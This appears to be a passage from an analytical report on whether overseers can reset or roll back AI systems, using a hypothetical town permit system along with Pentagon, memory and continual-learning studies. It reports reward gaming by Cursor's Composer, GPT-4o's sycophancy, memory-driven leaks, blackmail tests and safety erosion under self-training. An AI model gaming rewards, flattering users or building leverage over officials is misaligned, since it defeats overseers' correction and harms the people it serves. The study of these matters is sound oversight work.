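But popularity is also a good reason to keep a system, so the test of entrenchment is whether the people in charge can remove it when they want to. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August, reversed the decision almost at once, and retired it six months later. This entrenchment was weak and temporary. It seems to have ended because the model stayed available alongside a replacement while most users gradually stopped using it, so the outside influence in the earlier formula faded. A town might find such a transition harder to arrange, since its residents can't each choose their own permit system.

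### Institutions that have built their work around a model

Institutions can come to depend on a model even if nobody is fond of it. The best-documented case is the US Defense Department's effort to remove Claude in 2026. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the department's requirements for classified networks, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only model authorised there. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. At the end of February, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to phase them out.

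An official said of cutting ties with Anthropic, "It will be an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle," in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realized how dependent they might be on one supplier.

Estimates of how long removal would take varied widely:

- Unnamed people who spoke to Defense One (2026) thought it could take twelve months or longer to replace the capability.
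- Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, expected certification of the replacements to take 12 to 18 months, Fine Day Radio reported.
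- Michael was "pretty confident" of finishing within the six months, in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic*.

Michael was nearly right. Breaking Defense (2026) worked out from successive memos that the deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The work on Maven, the Palantir platform through which the department used Claude to analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Palantir's technology chief then said that the change had not hampered operations, according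 to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026), though Palantir, as a contractor, has a strong incentive to sound reassuring.

Removal took about seven months, and very little of that time can have gone on replacing the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another is simple. The surrounding work was slow because whatever replaced Claude needed security approval and staff had to disconnect each integration separately. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, advice to contractors from the law firm Taft, adds that they would have to rework internal tools, data pipelines and prompts for other models.

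People had adapted to Claude too. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how operators come to over-rely on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's usual mistakes while the new model made different ones. A Food and Drug Administration employee told NOTUS that reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts, and that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

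Resetting Claude to its 2024 state would have left the integrations, certificates and habits as they were. The share of this influence inside the system, in the earlier formula, was therefore close to zero. The Pentagon, rather than Claude, had created the dependence by putting one useful product into many places, and the resulting leverage belonged to Anthropic more than to the model.

That leverage didn't get Anthropic its terms, because the government was willing to pay for the move and other developers wanted the business. However, a department memo of 6 March, described in Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), allowed exemptions for critical work "where no viable alternative exists". Such a rule lets a system stay longest in the places that depend on it most. That may be unavoidable in a war, and Ticong (2026) notes in *Pentagon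 Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* that the military was reportedly using Claude in Iran just after the order. Under a similar rule, a small town with one IT officer and no alternative supplier might end up relying on exemptions.

Michael concluded from the episode that several models should be in service. He called relying on only one a mistake, with or without a dispute. The town could have another developer's model handle one application in ten, so that the connections are already in place and the staff know its quirks. This costs more than a monthly reset, but it addresses a kind of power that resets can't.

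### Actions that a rollback does not reverse

On a Tuesday the permit system approves the demolition of an old mill, and the owner's contractor starts the same afternoon. On Wednesday the council discovers that the system misread the heritage register. The council then restores the January copy of the system, but the mill has already been demolished.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues, in its analysis of the European Union's AI Act, that a rollback requires a clearly defined "safe state" to return to, and that there may not be one for an agent that takes consequential and irreversible actions. Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for human overseers to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. The Act therefore seems to assume that a safe state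 exists, an assumption the paper calls naive when the system is an agent.

Article 14 is about reversing outputs, which a rollback does not do. A provider that only restored an earlier checkpoint would leave every permit in force. The Act also puts most of the burden on the provider, which must design the means of oversight, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the organisation using the system has no clear duty to put them into practice. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

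Some actions can be reversed in principle but still bind whoever comes next, as Moses's bond contracts did. If the permit system drafts a ten-year software contract and the council signs it, the town still owes ten years of fees after the system is reset.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. The permit office could, for example, have demolition permits take effect three weeks after the decision, which gives an official time to object. The delay has to be longer than it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, when a three-week delay would already have ended.

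## How persistent memory changes what a reset erases

*Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation RAND, advises operators to disable, encrypt or purge an AI system's stored memory once they no longer need it. A town could go further and give its permit system no memory, but the clerks would then have to tell it the fire officer's hours every morning. If the system has a memory, it keeps useful notes like that in the same store as the note about the deputy mayor.

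### How a note gets into memory and back out

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, follow a memory from writing and storage through retrieval and use to sharing and deletion. (Most of them work for MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems.) The June note about the hotel could go through these steps:

1. The permit system writes a note about the deputy mayor's request. Agents also write notes when a user tells them to remember something, or when a program summarises a finished conversation.
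2. At the end of the month, a background process condenses June's 50 notes into one page. One line says that the mayor's office takes an interest in hotels.
3. The software indexes both the note and the page. A common method turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. In November somebody applies to open a guest house. The software computes an embedding for the application and fetches the few stored entries that are closest to it, including the two from June.
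5. The software pastes those entries into the model's context, where the model reads them together with the application. It drafts a reply and perhaps writes a new note.

The request now exists in at least two places, and deleting the original note leaves the summary. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer, more simply keeps its memory in plain text files, much like Anthropic's memory for agents.

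### What ChatGPT and Claude keep

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, released in April 2024, mostly saved what users told it to save. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through a user's past chats and selects what to keep. A much stronger version, released in June 2026, also revises old entries, so a trip to Singapore planned for July is recorded as a past trip once the month is over.

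According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them, but the summary may omit details.

Claude acquired a comparable memory later. BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations* reported in August 2025 that Claude could search old chats but had no broad memory of the user. By March 2026 every Claude user had persistent memory, according to Syracuse University, and it is now on by default for personal accounts. Claude saves short entries by topic during a conversation, and Anthropic says they include "people and places in your work and life". Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it never saves criminal history, immigration status or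 government ID numbers. These rules exclude much of what a blackmailer would want, but probably not the deputy mayor's request, which looks like ordinary work.

Users want memory because repeating themselves is tedious. In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure, and ChatGPT names the part that fits the photographer's camera housing instead of the generic checklist it gives without memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of drafting an update for a manager when Claude already knows who she is and how she likes updates written.

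Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI measured improvements in memory between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's score for recalling facts about the user rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent, for following preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 percent, and for keeping information up to date from 52.2 to 75.1 percent.

### Which effects of memory researchers have measured

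Those scores measure only how much memory helps with the work. Accumulated notes can also cause drift, where a system comes to behave differently from the one the town tested, and notes about particular people could give it leverage over them. Researchers have begun to measure drift, but they don't yet seem to have measured leverage built up from months of ordinary notes, since Anthropic's blackmail tests supplied the secret in a single batch of emails.

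The closest evidence on leverage concerns how agents accumulate personal information. Lin and colleagues describe simulated conversations over several sessions in which agents mentioned or assumed personal details they had stored. The simulated users' replies confirmed or added to those details, which strengthened the stored profile. Nobody had told the agents to collect anything. When the researchers suppressed such remarks, this feedback loop weakened and the agents' responses kept much of their quality.

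The most direct test of changing behaviour is *Remembering More, Risking More*, in which Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent becomes less safe as it accumulates ordinary memories, with no attacker involved. Counting an agent's mistakes over time doesn't answer this, because the material it handles may also change. When they ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations built up whether or not the agent had a memory. The emails were becoming more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

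They therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. They fed an agent the first 200 messages of a stream, froze its memory, and gave it 40 test messages, called probes, without letting it save anything from them. Then they rebuilt the memory from the first 400 messages and gave it the same 40 probes, and so on. Each probe also went to the same model without any memory. A response counted as a *memory-induced violation* if three conditions held:

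- An AI judge found it unsafe, for example because it leaked private information or made a promise the agent had no authority to make.
- The response without memory was safe.
- The unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved from memory.

If U(x, ℓ) is 1 when probe x produces such a violation after ℓ messages, and 0 otherwise, the violation rate is

q(ℓ) = (1/40) × Σ U(x, ℓ)

where the sum runs over the 40 probes. Besides the Enron mailboxes, the researchers used two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. They compared eight memory architectures.

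| Architecture | What it keeps | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Full Memory | Every entry, word for word | Everything, in the order stored |
| Short-Term Memory | Only the latest entries | The latest entries |
| Long-Term Memory | Every entry, word for word | Entries closest in meaning to the message |
| Generative Agents | Entries, plus reflections on them | Entries scored by age, importance and meaning |
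| MemoryBank | Summaries that replace the original entries | Summaries close in meaning |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Each entry with its own summary | Often the summaries, after a model filters them |
| MemGPT | A queue of recent entries, an archive and running summaries | Archived items and summaries close in meaning |
| MemTree | A tree in which upper levels summarise lower ones | Branches close in meaning |

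Violation rates generally rose as memories accumulated. On the two invented streams, the rates for Long-Term Memory, Generative Agents, Self-Controlled Memory and MemTree rose most, to between 0.3 and 0.5. The rate for Short-Term Memory stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. The Enron rates were lower but showed the same pattern. The rise mostly persisted when the researchers shuffled the messages before building the memory, so it depended mainly on how much the memory contained and less on the order of the messages.

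In a typical failure, the agent used an old fact as if it were current. A student asked about graduating in May 2024, and the registrar's assistant said she still needed 29 credits, a figure from a 2023 audit. Summaries caused a different error. An assistant had condensed two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, which appeared in none of the emails.

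Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the differences between architectures to how widely each one searches its past and how much it relies on summaries. Their evidence for wide searching is better. Long-Term Memory stores no summaries, yet it was among the architectures that rose most. They also describe Generative Agents as often retrieving summaries, but according to their appendix, it mostly retrieves original text.

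The rates are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would fail, because the researchers chose probes that had already caused at least one architecture to fail in a pilot. A random set of probes showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The judge was also too strict. In a sample of 855 pairs of responses, it flagged 161 memory-induced violations, and a human reviewer agreed with only 81 of them. On the registrar stream, the reviewer agreed with fewer than a third of the flagged violations.

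The judge wrongly flagged 112 responses written with memory but only 35 written without, so its errors depend on whether memory is present, and they might also become more common as memory grows. It is therefore less certain than the researchers suggest that the errors raise all the rates equally and so can't create a trend.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it had no judge. The researchers planted unique fake credentials, so a simple text search could detect a leak. They gave 20 programming tasks to agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. For each task, the agent had its own note on how to do the work, and following that note carelessly would expose a password or other credential. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens (fragments of words) of harmless notes about other programming work.

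In all seven combinations of model and platform tested, leaks became more frequent as memory grew. With GPT-5.4, the leak rate reached 0.10 on OpenClaw (two of 20 tasks) and 0.30 on SecLaw (six of 20). No agent pointed out the danger. The samples are small, but the risky note was the same throughout, so the harmless notes around it must have caused the increase.

At 25 words each, the permit system's 600 notes would total about 15,000 words, or roughly 20,000 tokens. If the town tested its delegate in January with an empty memory, the results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in December, even though the weights are identical and every note is harmless.

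### Drift through repeated summaries

Memories can also change without any new information. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they like mildly spicy food. One round of summarising turns this into "likes spicy food" and another into "loves very spicy food", until the assistant suggests wings made with ghost peppers. In the permit office, a note that an architect twice forgot the drainage plan could become one that the architect is careless, and later that the architect's applications need extra checks.

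Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unalterable log of the original events and periodically correcting the working memory against it. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewritings could be as large as Tε. Correcting the memory after every N rewritings keeps the error below about Nε, plus whatever the correction misses. A permit system that rewrote its notes weekly could build up an error of 52ε in a year, but only about 4ε if it corrected them against the log every four weeks. By the same reasoning, regular resets keep informal power below P(T).

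The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how large ε is or whether real errors add up in one direction. One step of the process has some experimental support. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers questioned the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agent relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, worry that stored memory can become "silently authoritative" in this way, with a system treating a passing remark as established knowledge.

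A permanent log helps against drift but makes the leverage problem worse, because it keeps the deputy mayor's exact words. The town could store the log where only an auditor can read it, but then the permit system would need someone else to make the corrections.

### Whether deleted content is gone

Deleting a conversation with Claude or ChatGPT doesn't delete the memories made from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered fact from ChatGPT to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the fact, and to remove it from files, connected apps and the memory summary. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but leaves the source in place.

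Lin and colleagues found the same difficulty across the research literature. One item can leave copies or traces in raw logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, shared stores and audit records. In one study they describe, agents had learned new procedures from older, harmful ones. Removing the originals recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more but not all of it.

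A thorough deletion can destroy a lot of useful memory. LinEra, a system covered in the survey, records every source that was visible when the agent wrote a memory. When a user deletes a source, LinEra makes everything derived from it unreadable. The researchers tested it on ten long conversations and deleted 1 percent of the turns:

| How the agent summarised | Derived memories lost | Question-answering score before and after |
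|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions at a time | 73.0 percent | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| Four turns at a time | 3.8 percent | 31.8 → 30.7 |

A monthly page that draws on 50 notes is a bad design if the town might need to remove one of them. Deleting from small notes with few sources takes much less work, and in this test these notes also led to better answers before any deletion.

To check that a deletion worked, someone has to try to get the information back. Lin and colleagues define *verified forgetting* as a limit on how often such attempts succeed. For every deleted item X, they require

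Pr(a probe reveals X after deletion) ≤ ε

where the tester fixes ε, the kinds of probe and the means of access in advance. The tester should also confirm that the probes could reveal X before the deletion, since otherwise a failure to find it afterwards proves nothing. A comparison with a system that never received X shows how often a model would simply guess it.

If the town asked its permit system 300 varied questions about the deputy mayor and no answer mentioned the request, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such questions would reveal it. But this test wouldn't cover kinds of question nobody had thought to ask, or rule out a technician finding the request by reading the disks.

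### Five ways to limit a memory

A full wipe removes all 600 notes, so nobody has to judge which are dangerous. But the town also loses everything the system has learned about architects and drainage plans, and the agent starts collecting notes on people again the next day. A wipe can also be less complete than it seems. If a ChatGPT user switches memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the old chats. The town would also have to put the conversation logs out of the system's reach.

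Expiry dates are gentler. Lam and colleagues suggest giving each memory a relevance score that falls with time,

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the system last retrieved the memory, η sets how slowly memories fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The software drops a memory when w falls below a threshold. With η = 90 days and κ = 1, an unused note falls to half its initial score after 62 days. However, a note that the system retrieves once a month never falls below 0.72. If hotel applications arrive every few weeks, the note about the deputy mayor could last indefinitely, while advice about a rare type of building disappears.

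Having each entry expire a fixed period after it was written would solve this, provided that summaries take the date of their oldest source. The flat results for Short-Term Memory, which in effect has a very early expiry date, suggest that this can prevent much of the increase in violations. However, the system would have to relearn anything that comes up only once a year.

The town could instead reset the memory to an approved copy every month. Staff might choose 200 notes about procedures, leave out everything about particular people, and test the system with those notes loaded. Each reset would erase at most a month of new lessons, but it would also restore any mistakes in the approved notes. Staff would need to repeat the tests whenever they added notes, because the Al-Tawaha experiments suggest that even harmless additions can change behaviour.

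An old copy can also bring back information that the town has since deleted. If an applicant had their personal details removed in March, restoring the memory from January would bring those details back. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to match the old one except where current deletions and access rules change it.

Human review of readable notes keeps the most useful information, since a reviewer can remove the entry about the deputy mayor and keep the fire officer's hours. Reviewing 50 notes a month at a minute each would take less than an hour. But a reviewer would probably pass the note about a careless architect, and might miss several entries that are harmless alone but damaging in combination. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also points out that reading an entry doesn't show whether it changes what the agent does. The reviewer also learns the deputy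 mayor's secret, and a human who reads everything the system learns about officials could gain the leverage that the town wanted to keep away from the AI.

Software can do some of the checking. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines an agent's retrieved memories before the agent answers. On the two invented streams it caught 97 and 98 percent of the violations, but about half of its warnings were false alarms. After a warning, the agent can answer without memory or pass the case to a person. This is meant to prevent violations in the agent's replies, but the sensitive notes remain in the store.

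Keeping a separate memory for each task or person limits how far information can spread. In a test that Lin and colleagues describe, an assistant with one pooled memory revealed some users' entries to others, and splitting the memory by user prevented those leaks. The permit system could keep one memory for each application and close it when the case ends. It would then have to relearn the fire officer's hours in every case, unless the town also gave it a shared store for procedures. Separation doesn't prevent errors within a case, such as an outdated address, and the memory for the hotel's application would still contain the deputy mayor's request. But the system couldn't bring up that request while handling the deputy mayor's own application for a garage.

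These methods work better in combination, because useful notes tend to be about procedures and dangerous ones about people. The town could put notes about procedures into an approved copy that it restores each month, and keep notes about people with the case so that they expire with it. The weak point is sorting the notes, because one like "the mayor's office prefers early notice of hotel applications" sounds like a procedure but records what particular officials want.

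### Pressure to remember more

Even a limit that works may not last if users dislike it. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that became hostile or declared its love for the user in some long conversations. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited each session to five turns, after which the user had to start again with a cleared context. The limit seemed likely to inconvenience few users, since Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

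Users asked for longer chats almost immediately, and Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and to 30 by June. Microsoft was also improving the chatbot during those months, so demand doesn't explain the whole increase. The limit reset only the context, since the chatbot had no lasting memory of its users. Still, people objected to losing a few minutes of conversation, and a town's staff would lose more if a wipe removed a year of notes.

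Anthropic has recently made some of Claude's memory controls less strict. In late August 2026, according to Anthropic, switching memory off for a whole organisation immediately deleted every member's entries. By late November, the same switch kept the entries, which could be used again if an administrator turned memory back on. One likely reason is that an administrator could otherwise destroy months of colleagues' work by mistake. Projects within Claude used to have separate memories, but Claude can now also use what it learns in a project elsewhere, unless the user turns this off. In most organisations created since 31 October, memory is on by default for each member.

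Organisations that set their own retention period for chats can now apply it to memory as well, so that Claude's entries expire if nothing updates them for that long. But administrators still can't open or edit individual members' memories directly, and Anthropic's logs don't record members' edits to them. A town that used such a product for its permits would have to review the memory entries through data exports, which include them. It would also need to check after each product update what switching memory off does to the stored entries.

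## How continual learning changes the cost of a rollback

Deleting notes from memory doesn't help if the system has learned the same things in its weights. Suppose the town turns on continual learning, so that every night a training program adjusts the permit system's weights to make well-received replies more likely and badly received ones less likely. By December the system asks for drainage plans at the right moment without a note, but it may also have become more lenient with hotels.

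A clerk could read all 600 notes in a day or two, but the year's learning in the weights consists of small changes to billions of numbers, none of which means much by itself. The changes also overlap, because training on a drainage case alters many of the same weights the model uses for hotels. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Revisiting the Past* when they tried to remove particular training data from finished models. They suspect that the data's traces become "entangled with knowledge the model has already acquired".

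### Which deployed systems learn from use

Most language models in use today don't keep learning after deployment. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, says that deployed models "remain largely static". When agents improve with use, developers often change only the text and software around the model. *SEABench* (2026) calls such updates a popular choice, especially for agents built on frontier models whose weights the operator can't access. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* expects these updates to spread first because they are cheap, easy to inspect and reversible. It describes routine weight updates as a problem of both trust and tools.

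The clearest exception is Cursor, a company that sells AI programming software. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new checkpoint and collects users' reactions to it within two hours, then trains on those reactions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

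0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training pushes the model to speak up only when p is above 25 percent. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28 percent more often.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a larger model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and deploys the new version if it passes a set of tests checking that it isn't significantly worse.

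Composer also learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded training examples that contained them. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards. A permit system that learned from applicants' ratings might similarly learn to request one more drawing instead of refusing the application.

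Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because people who need working code complain. That is plausible for programmers, but an applicant who gets a permit too easily has no reason to complain.

Evidence of similar practice elsewhere is limited. Aigazine reported that each week xAI's Grok 4.20 collects feedback, learns from it and is tested before release, but this would also describe a system whose developers change only its instructions. Other work is still research. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* presents a way to retrain one shared model from the experience of a fleet of robots. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights and became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 unseen maths problems.

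*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes another research method, the sleep framework, in which a model takes in new data during an active phase, using layers that change quickly. In a sleep phase, it transfers what it has learned to newly added weights in layers that change more slowly. An operator might be able to clear the fast layers easily before a sleep phase, but would find it harder to separate out the new lessons afterwards.

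### The price of going back

The longer the system has been learning, the more the town loses by rolling it back. Continual learning doesn't make the rollback technically harder, because a checkpoint is a set of files, and the town can load January's as easily in December as in February.

Suppose that learning could eventually save the permit staff 200 hours a month, and that after t months it saves

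s(t) = 200 × (1 − e^(−t/6))

hours a month. The savings grow quickly at first and then level off. If the town restores the January weights and lets the system start learning again, it goes through the same curve from the beginning. Adding up the difference over all the following months gives a total loss of 6 × s(t) hours.

| Rolled back after | Cases learned from | What the restored system no longer knows | Staff time lost |
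|---|---|---|---|
| One day | About 8 | A better wording for one letter | 7 hours |
| One month | 250 | What the busiest architects tend to leave out, and what the fire officer needs to see | 184 hours |
| One year | 3,000 | All of that, the building code that changed in April, rare types of building, and the fee software the town installed in August | 1,038 hours |

After a day, nobody in the office would notice the rollback, and after a month it would be a nuisance. After a year it would be a serious problem, because the town no longer has a clerk who could run the permit desk without the system. The formula caps the loss at 1,200 hours, but that assumes somebody is there to do the work while the system relearns it, and otherwise applications would wait.

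The more hours a rollback takes up, the more suspicion the town needs before ordering one. Suppose a hidden fault would lead to 2,000 hours of checks and appeals, and a rollback would certainly remove it. The rollback would then save time on average if the chance of a fault is above 0.3 percent after a day of learning, 9 percent after a month and 52 percent after a year. (The threshold would rise more slowly if the fault did more damage the longer it had been there.) Resets were attractive partly because the town could order them without suspecting anything. After a year of learning, it would want to think a fault more likely than not, which is close to what it would need to remove a human official for cause.

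An AI delegate can become entrenched without secrets, friends or threats if it is too useful to reset. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was different, since it lay in integrations and staff habits, which a reset would not have changed. The permit system is indispensable because of what it has learned, which is stored in its weights. A rollback would erase all of that, so the town hesitates, and the premise that those in charge *will* order the reset fails.

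Resetting the weights every month would keep the loss from each rollback small, but the system would then save an average of only about 16 hours a month, instead of nearly 200. Few towns would pay for continual learning on those terms. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems trained by reward should never stop adapting after deployment, because the conditions they work in keep changing. A town that agreed with them would see each reset as a step backwards. Better methods for continual learning would add to the pressure against resetting. One obstacle is that models tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, but Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

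### Whether learning in use weakens safety training

Several experiments suggest that continual learning can weaken a model's safety training as well as add skills, even when none of the new data is harmful. This gives the town a reason not to leave the system alone.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after *self-training*, in which a model learns from tasks or data it generates. Every model trained on data it had generated gave fewer safe responses afterwards. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps on a standard set of harmful requests, and found that safety declined gradually. An operator who discovered such a decline late would have no obvious date to roll back to.

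A computer-using agent in the same study stopped avoiding phishing websites after its self-training. When the researchers tried to repair one model with extra safety training, its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original rate. Some of the models were base versions, which developers have not yet trained to refuse harmful requests, so they had less safety training to lose than a deployed assistant would.

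Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started from three small models that did have that training. They ran two self-training methods for 500 steps and measured how often each model refused 520 harmful requests. With the first method, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0 percent | 69.9 percent |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7 percent | 75.4 percent |
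| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2 percent | 72.1 percent |

Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, while the models' reasoning scores kept improving. The second method produced much the same decline.

Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drop in refusals during self-training. They identified a small group of internal features, less than 2 percent of the total, that seemed to drive refusals. When they switched these features off in the Llama model, its refusal rate fell to 48.7 percent, whereas changing a random group of the same size had no consistent effect. They then added a penalty during self-training for any change in how these features behaved, and refusals stayed above 95 percent with about the same gains in skill. Too strong a penalty also makes models refuse harmless requests. The researchers say their setting kept such refusals below 18 percent, which would still be far too many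 for a permit office. The paper gives two different values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, so it is hard to tell which produced the main results.

The most surprising result comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. In *self-distillation*, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt x together with an extra cue f, the student sees only the prompt, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. In one version, the quantity that training reduces is

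Σ KL( π(next word | x, f) ‖ π(next word | x) )

summed over the words of an answer that the teacher wrote, where π is the model's probability for each possible next word and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The updated student then becomes the teacher for the next round.

The researchers used 20 harmful prompts that the models initially refused or answered safely, so in the first round each model learned from its own safe answers. The cue was a harmless word such as "Excellent". Over successive rounds, Phi-4's compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 26 to 94 percent, and Qwen3's rose from 31 to 97 percent. Their performance on maths and following instructions held up. When the fixed cue was replaced with feedback from a simulated user, who praised the early refusals, Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64 percent. But a cue telling the model not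 to help did not make it less safe.

These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported the round of training at which each model scored as most harmful. The models did not become misaligned when the researchers replaced the harmful prompts with randomly chosen harmless ones, but they did when the researchers used a mathematical search to select harmless prompts that would cause misalignment.

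All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and their training mostly included nothing meant to preserve safety. The experiments therefore don't show that Composer or any other deployed system has become less safe. Jackson and colleagues report on usefulness, speed and reward tricks, but give no figures on harmful requests. The experiments do show that tests of usefulness can miss a loss of safety, since the models kept or improved their skills while they refused fewer harmful requests.

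### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o, a model with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI trained each new version separately rather than having the model learn continuously, and had released five major updates in about a year. But the April update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so their feedback still shaped the weights.

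According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also contained changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward that had kept the model from flattering users. Users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the good scores over their unease.

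The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions. On Sunday night, in response to these complaints and its own monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

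The reversal was quick partly because OpenAI still had the previous version and ran the model on servers it controlled. It also caused little disruption, because the new version had been in general use for only three days and hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, although OpenAI did lose the update's intended improvements. The fault was easy to see because millions of people were talking to the model, and many of them noticed within hours that it praised everything they wrote.

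A permit system that had become a little too lenient with hotels would be harder to catch. Few of the town's applications come from hotels, and the owners who benefit would keep quiet. If the town took a year to notice, the bottom row of the first table would apply instead of the top one.

### Approving each update before release

OpenAI concluded that behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability should be able to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the scores look good. The town could apply a similar check to its permit system by keeping the system's weights fixed and collecting lessons in a separate copy. Officials would test that copy once a month and put it into service if it passed.

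Each approved version would then become the new vetted state, so a rollback would erase at most a month of learning. This is probably the most practical compromise, but each month's learning would build on any faults the earlier tests missed.

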